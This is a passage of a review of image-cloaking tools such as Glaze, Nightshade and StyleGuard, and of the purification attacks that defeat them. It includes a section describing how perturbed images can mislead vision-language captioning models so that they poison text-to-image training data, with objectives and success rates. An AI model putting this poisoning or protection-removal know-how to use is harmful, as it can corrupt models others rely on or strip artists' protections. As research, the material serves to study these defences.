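UnGANable normally searches for a small change that moves a face's features as far as possible from the original. The team inserted an image-to-image model into the search:

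$$\max_{\hat{x}}\ L\big(F(D(\hat{x})),\,F(x)\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad |D(\hat{x})-x|_\infty<\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ the protected image, $D$ the image-to-image model that removes the perturbation, $F$ the feature extractor and $L$ the difference between two sets of features. No pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The goal is thus to find an image that, after cleaning, still looks like the original but has very different features.

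The search made little progress with the image-to-image model in place. $L$ kept rising in the ordinary search, but here it levelled off after four rounds, probably because each cleaning wiped out most of the previous round's gain. The protection survived the second time on three of 17 images where the attack had already defeated it.

SIREN adds a coating that carries over into the output of any model trained on the image, so that a detector can trace it. When FLUX was included in SIREN's training, detection fell from 99.1% to zero. Pleimling and colleagues present this as a defeat for attack-aware protection, but the result is hard to interpret because they checked the new coating with a detector from the ordinary training run, which had never learned to recognise it. Still, the training error rose instead of falling, so the coating probably never formed properly. This suggests that this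 training procedure failed, but it is weaker evidence that no coating could survive.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, explain why it is generally hard to design protection that survives removal. To find the best perturbation, software would have to trace the effect of every pixel through all the steps of the removal, which takes enormous amounts of memory. Removal is also random, so the defender cannot design the perturbation for one predictable result. Cleaning the same picture twice gives two results that differ from each other far more than the protected picture differs from the original.

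The removal models studied also work directly on pixels and lack the encoder whose output a perturbation can easily distort. They do not train on the protected picture, so it cannot poison their training. They keep the picture's broad structure and redraw only its fine detail, so a perturbation can influence only that detail.

Yang and colleagues therefore stopped trying to make the perturbation survive removal intact. Their method, AntiPure, makes the removal model leave faint grid-like flaws, which fine-tuning then amplifies. They tested it on faces and scored how closely the generated faces matched the real person. On one set of celebrity photographs, the score was 0.69 without protection. After removal, it was 0.64 for the best older method and 0.61 for AntiPure. Longer cleaning strengthened AntiPure but weakened the older method. The gain is modest, and the generated faces still resemble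 the person. AntiPure also requires full access to the removal model, and Yang and colleagues call it a diagnostic tool, not a finished protection.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Another approach is to put the perturbation where removal models change the image least. These models redraw fine detail, so coarse patterns should last longer. Pleimling and colleagues recommend this direction because VINE resisted everything except cropping.

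*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four protections for photographs of faces, including one that concentrates its perturbation in fine detail to resist removal. All four failed after simple smoothing filters or more elaborate cleaning. The fine-detail version was somewhat harder to remove, but it gave little protection even before cleaning.

*BlurGuard* (2025) is designed to protect images from AI editing by making changes that contain very little fine detail. Its developers tried seven removal methods on each image and judged the protection by its result against the most successful one. They report that it withstood all seven, and that cleaning sometimes strengthened it. This is encouraging, but disrupting an edit is a different task from spoiling what a model learns about a style. Coarse changes are also harder to hide in flat areas of a painting.

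### StyleGuard and a later test of it

StyleGuard, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, is the closest of these methods to what an artist needs. It combines three aims. It increases the generator's errors, as Mist does. It also increases the errors of several removal models and upscalers, using one randomly chosen step of their work at a time to avoid the memory problem. The third aim concerns style:

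$$L_{\text{style}}=\|\mu_p-\mu_t\|^2+\|\sigma_p-\sigma_t\|^2-\|\mu_p-\mu_c\|^2-\|\sigma_p-\sigma_c\|^2$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the average and the spread of a picture's features, which together capture much of its style. The subscripts stand for the protected picture ($p$), a target picture in another style ($t$) and the clean original ($c$). Minimizing $L_{\text{style}}$ pulls the protected picture's style towards the target and away from the original. StyleGuard averages this loss over several encoders, so the perturbation depends less on any one of them.

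In the test that included Glaze, StyleGuard held precision at 0.00 after noisy upscaling and 0.03 after DiffPure. The best older method allowed 0.40 after upscaling. Li and colleagues tested with a different upscaler from the one used in the optimisation, which makes the result more convincing. They acknowledge that StyleGuard is weaker against commercial upscalers and against LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and trains a small set of added values. With LoRA on Stable Diffusion 2.1, precision was 0.16 even before any removal. Protecting one picture took about 20 minutes on a machine with eight graphics cards, which few artists own.

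In November 2026, a benchmark from Inha University in South Korea, *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026), tested StyleGuard under harder conditions. The researchers applied it and five other methods to 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art. They tried nine strengths, the highest more than twice the one in StyleGuard's own evaluation, and fine-tuned a model with LoRA on each protected artwork. Strong purification removed most of the protection, and no combination of method and strength then protected many of the artworks. Using LoRA may have put StyleGuard at a disadvantage, but forgers also use it.

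Kang and colleagues also found that protection worked much better on some artworks than on others, even before anyone tried to remove it. They set a threshold at which about half of the generated pictures had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When every artwork received the same treatment, 17.8% fell short of this threshold on one measure of style. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. The team's program, PATINA, uses a short trial to predict how hard each artwork will be to protect, then picks a method and strength for it. This cut the share that fell short to 3.8% at the same average visibility. That visibility was 0.15 on the LPIPS scale, three times the limit in the original Glaze survey, so many artists might not accept it. If a forger cleans the pictures first, PATINA is mainly useful for telling artists which works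 it cannot protect before they post them.

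## The Glaze team's answers and the dispute over whether protection can last

The Chicago team responded in writing to IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, and changed Glaze after the latter. It has said much less about LightShed. It has argued that Glaze and Nightshade are worth using even if someone eventually defeats them. Critics reply that when a protection fails, it also fails for every picture already posted, because nobody can update an image that a stranger has copied.

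### Answers to IMPRESS and noisy upscaling

Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, tested IMPRESS with code its developers had shared before publication. They objected mainly that the IMPRESS study relied on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned. When they repeated the test with two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the models trained on purified pictures produced images with obvious flaws. The same happened with Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, historical painters whose smooth, realistic surfaces IMPRESS would have to recover very precisely.

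They also objected to the genre classifier Cao's team used to score the results. A very bad Cubist picture is still recognisably Cubist, so a model can score well while producing nothing a forger could use. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the original Glaze paper, which reported a similar measure. The Glaze team says it dropped the measure with Glaze 1.1 in October 2023.

The two groups also disagreed about IMPRESS's side effects. Cao and colleagues had written that it "hardly impacts clean images", while the Chicago team found that it blurred them and removed texture. The team's response gives example pictures but no scores, so it shows that IMPRESS can fail but not how often.

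Hönig and colleagues told the Chicago team about noisy upscaling before making it public in June 2024. The team confirmed in a note on the Glaze website that the method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. The team had first tested its own upscaler, but after receiving the original code, it acknowledged that the original produced better pictures.

The note compares the added noise to shotgun pellets, which leave holes that the upscaler fills with estimated detail, so removing more of the perturbation also removes more of the artist's own detail. The team expects faces, textured paintings and high-contrast work to be damaged most. Protection on flat colours and smooth surfaces is more vulnerable, especially in styles such as anime that the generators have already learned. A forger could therefore use noisy upscaling on some of the smooth pictures that IMPRESS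 handles badly.

The Glaze team released Glaze 2.1 with what it called "short term tweaks" against noisy upscaling and said it was planning a stronger update. It published sample results for a detailed photograph, a textured work and a smoother one, but no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The team also rejected the view, which it attributed to Hönig and colleagues, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It noted that antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters are useful even though they can't guarantee protection against future attacks. It argued that artists are losing work now and will update their tools and "re-glaze" their images as needed.

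### After LightShed

The Chicago team never promised that Glaze and Nightshade would give lasting protection. Shawn Shan, who led the research on both tools, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that they are a deterrent and a temporary solution. Nightshade's website had warned that the tool was not future-proof before work on LightShed began. The Glaze website tells artists that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose art they have already protected.

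Neither Shan nor Ben Zhao, the Chicago professor who created Glaze with him, appears to have published a formal reply to LightShed or a technical fix. In July 2026 the Glaze website still listed only two known attacks on Glaze, IMPRESS and noisy upscaling. On its home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, the team presents version 2.2 as a Windows release that supports Nvidia's newer graphics cards. The team mentions no new resistance to removal, although on the same page it describes changes in version 2.1 to counter an attack. Version 2.2 may contain unannounced changes, but an attacker could retrain LightShed on it.

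The website also describes Glaze as working along a hidden "dimension" that differs for each artwork and is hard to locate. According to this explanation, adding noise, smoothing or resizing a picture does not break the protection. LightShed undermines the explanation because an attacker does not have to work out each picture's perturbation from scratch. Artists who read the page learn that Glaze may fail one day, but not that researchers have already built a tool that detects and removes such perturbations.

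The LightShed team puts the criticism more strongly. The announcement *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (TU Darmstadt, 2025) describes the tools as giving "only a false sense of protection". But the team does not want artists to give up on technical defences. In the University of Cambridge announcement, Foerster called for "more resilient, artist-centered protection strategies".

### The advantage of moving last

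People disagreed about whether defences can keep up with new attacks before Glaze existed. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues gave the first full argument that defences cannot keep up. They were writing about Fawkes, an earlier program from the Chicago lab that made Glaze. Fawkes alters photographs so that a face recognition system trained on them fails to identify the person later. The Glaze team cites the paper in its warning to artists.

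Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game played in rounds. In each round, people perturb new pictures and post them, and a company copies the pictures and trains a model. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the company keeps its copies of the old pictures, and people can no longer change the perturbations in them. If the company finds a training method in 2027 that resists every perturbation used up to 2025, it can train on the pictures from before 2026 and ignore the rest until it finds a way around the newer perturbations too. A perturbation must therefore work against all future models, while a new model has to resist only past perturbations. For this reason, the researchers deny that there is an arms race.

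They showed two ways the company could defeat the protection. In one, it runs the public tool on its own photographs and trains a model to treat the clean and protected versions of a face alike. Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, had pushed an ordinary model's error rate to between 55 and 77%, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After training on such pairs, the model recognised protected people as well as anyone else. A detector trained on similar pairs found protected pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, four years before LightShed reached a similar figure for Nightshade.

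The Chicago team keeps Glaze's source code closed to make such attacks harder, but this method needs only the program's output. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested that secret randomness, different for each user, might stop a company from learning a general defence. They left designing such a tool as an open problem and noted that it would still not help against a company that waits.

A simpler way to defeat the protection is to wait for a recognition model that it does not work against. Fawkes 1.0, released in April 2021, made the model it targeted fail every time, but it did not work against MagFace, a model published the month before. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also tested what happens when a person updates the tool, by protecting half of a person's pictures with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0. The model that had failed every time against version 1.0 alone now had an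 error rate of only 6%, because it could still learn the face from the older pictures.

That result matters for the Glaze team's advice to re-glaze, because an artist can replace the picture on a website but not the copy on someone else's disk. The comparison with antivirus software fails here, since antivirus software protects a computer that its owner can still update.

The argument applies only partly to art. A face recognition system can identify someone from one good match, and a single unprotected photograph online greatly weakened the protection in these tests. Glaze still succeeded in most ratings when only a quarter of an artist's pictures carried a perturbation. A face also stays recognisable for a decade or more, whereas an illustrator may care most about this year's commissions, so two years of protection could be valuable. However, a forger needs only about 20 pictures, and anything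 posted before Glaze came out in March 2023 went online without its protection. Waiting for newer models already seems to work in this field too, since perturbations made for an older generator barely affected the current editing systems that Zhao and colleagues tried.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warned that Fawkes can give people false confidence, leaving those who would never have posted their photographs without it with less privacy than before. This concern applies less to artists, most of whom must post their work to earn a living. But Foerster has pointed out that companies could remove perturbations without saying so. Artists would then not know that the protection had stopped working, and might keep posting work they would otherwise have withheld.

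### Raising the cost of unlicensed training

Protection can deter companies without being permanent. If removing perturbations costs a company more than licensing art, or leaves it with worse training data, the company has a reason to negotiate with artists. Even a removal method that always works costs money to run, and new perturbations may force the company to develop another.

The Chicago lab has measured how much computing time one removal method, DiffPure, needs. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) found that processing 50,000 images on a single Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card would take more than 26 days, or about 45 seconds per image. At that speed, cleaning the 600 million images of LAION-Aesthetic in a month would take over 10,000 such cards.

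That would be a serious expense, but a company that can detect protected pictures does not have to clean the others. If 1% of the images carry a perturbation, about 100 cards could clean them in a month. Detection adds some expense, though LightShed keeps it low. A forger with 20 pictures by one artist could clean them with DiffPure in 15 minutes. The cost argument therefore offers some support for Nightshade, which is aimed at bulk scraping, and almost none for Glaze.

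DiffPure also damaged the pictures. Wu and colleagues used a model called CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption, and the average score fell from 0.31 to 0.24 after cleaning. More than a quarter of the training set then scored below 0.2, the usual cutoff for discarding a pair, and a generator trained on the cleaned images produced clearly worse pictures. However, the team cleaned every image, including the unprotected ones, and used DiffPure's default settings. It did not test the method on Glaze or Nightshade. A company that cleaned only flagged pictures would leave most of its data intact, and it could discard any cleaned pictures that came out badly.

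The damage caused by removing protection is a more serious obstacle to style mimicry. Noisy upscaling did not fully restore quality in the study by Hönig and colleagues, which fits the Glaze team's claim that removing the protection also removes some of the style. But this loss is unlikely to deter a forger whose customers accept slightly worse copies.

Little is known about how AI companies respond to these tools. MIT Technology Review asked the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and only OpenAI replied. Its spokesperson did not address data poisoning directly but said that the company was always working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level, in *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*, took the remark as a sign that the tools work. That reads too much into it, because a company may prepare for an attack that has never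 harmed it. The remark suggests that OpenAI would rather make its models resistant than pay artists to stop, but it is not evidence that any company has licensed art because of Glaze or Nightshade.

### Misleading the models that write captions

The evidence on how companies prepare their training data is better. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 text-to-image models and found usable documentation for ten, nine of which had trained on images from the internet. Since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, the developers of every documented model have used a vision-language model, which produces text from a picture, to caption their training images. Posting a picture with a false caption achieves little, because the vision-language model replaces the caption. Recaptioning does not affect Nightshade, because its captions are already correct. But the Chicago researchers acknowledge that Nightshade's poison probably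 transfers poorly from one generator to another.

Their alternative is to mislead the captioning model. To poison "cat", they perturb a picture of a statue so that the captioning model describes a cat. The company then trains its generator on a statue with a caption about a cat. Several companies may use the same captioning model, so one perturbation could affect several generators. For a version designed to survive a company's defences, they solve

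$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(\mathrm{JPEG}(x_r+\delta)),\,\phi(x_t)\big)-\alpha\cdot \mathrm{sim}(x_r+\delta,\,C_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\epsilon$$

Here $x_r$ is the statue picture, $\delta$ the perturbation, $x_t$ a picture of a cat and $C_t$ that picture's caption. The function $\phi$ extracts the features that the captioning model uses. The first term makes the statue picture resemble the cat picture in feature space even after JPEG compression. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, raises the CLIP similarity between the perturbed statue picture and the cat caption, so that a filter for mismatched pairs does not flag the pair. No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

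With 125 mislabelled images per concept, the basic attack made generators produce the wrong thing 95% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean model. JPEG compression before captioning stopped the mislabelling completely, but an adapted version of the attack still succeeded on 89% of images. A filter for mismatched captions caught all of the basic attack's images but only 6% of the adapted ones.

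These results show that a perturbation can sometimes survive a defence that the perturbation's designer knows about, whereas the attempts to protect faces against image-to-image models failed. However, DiffPure cut the adapted attack's success to 1.7%. The results also depend on the artist knowing the company's defences, which companies do not usually publish.

Wu and colleagues also tested a version that needs no access to the captioning model. It misled Microsoft's commercial captioning service on 42% of images and Google's on 45%. When the team fine-tuned a generator on the images that had worked, the poisoning succeeded 82% and 73% of the time. After the team reported the weakness, Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

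The same version misled two open captioning models on 73% and 81% of images, but a third, CogVLM, on only 19%. The team thinks this is because CogVLM uses a newer image encoder that was trained differently. A company could therefore use the waiting strategy here too, by switching to a newer captioning model and recaptioning all its old pictures. Microsoft charged $0.60 per 1,000 captions and Google $1.50, so recaptioning 600 million pictures would cost between $360,000 and $900,000. That is a real expense, but hardly enough to make a large AI company license art instead. Wu and colleagues claim only that a "cat-and-mouse game" would make training more expensive and the training data worse.

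### Platforms, licences and the law

Artists can also use measures that do not depend on altering pixels. Some rely on platforms, and the portfolio site ArtStation took new steps in September 2026, as Foley reported in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (2026). But a platform's rules and tags do not block outside scrapers. Cara, a social platform for artists founded by the photographer Zhang Jingna, marks its pages with "NoAI" tags, yet scrapers targeted it three times in August 2026, according to Nanda's *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (2026). Licensing would pay artists for the use of their work. *The Great AI Art Heist*, in Chicago magazine, recounts that Zhao at first suggested something similar, which was to track how much of an artist's work went into a model and give the artist a share of the profit. Artists who want to license their work are in a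 stronger position if unlicensed use is illegal, but copyright protects particular works, not a style. Removing a perturbation might separately violate Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. Shan and colleagues argued in 2023 that applying Glaze probably counts both as an explicit opt-out from training and as such a measure, though they left open whether the section covers Glaze and its removal. Anyone can view a Glaze-protected picture, so a court might find that the perturbation does not control access.
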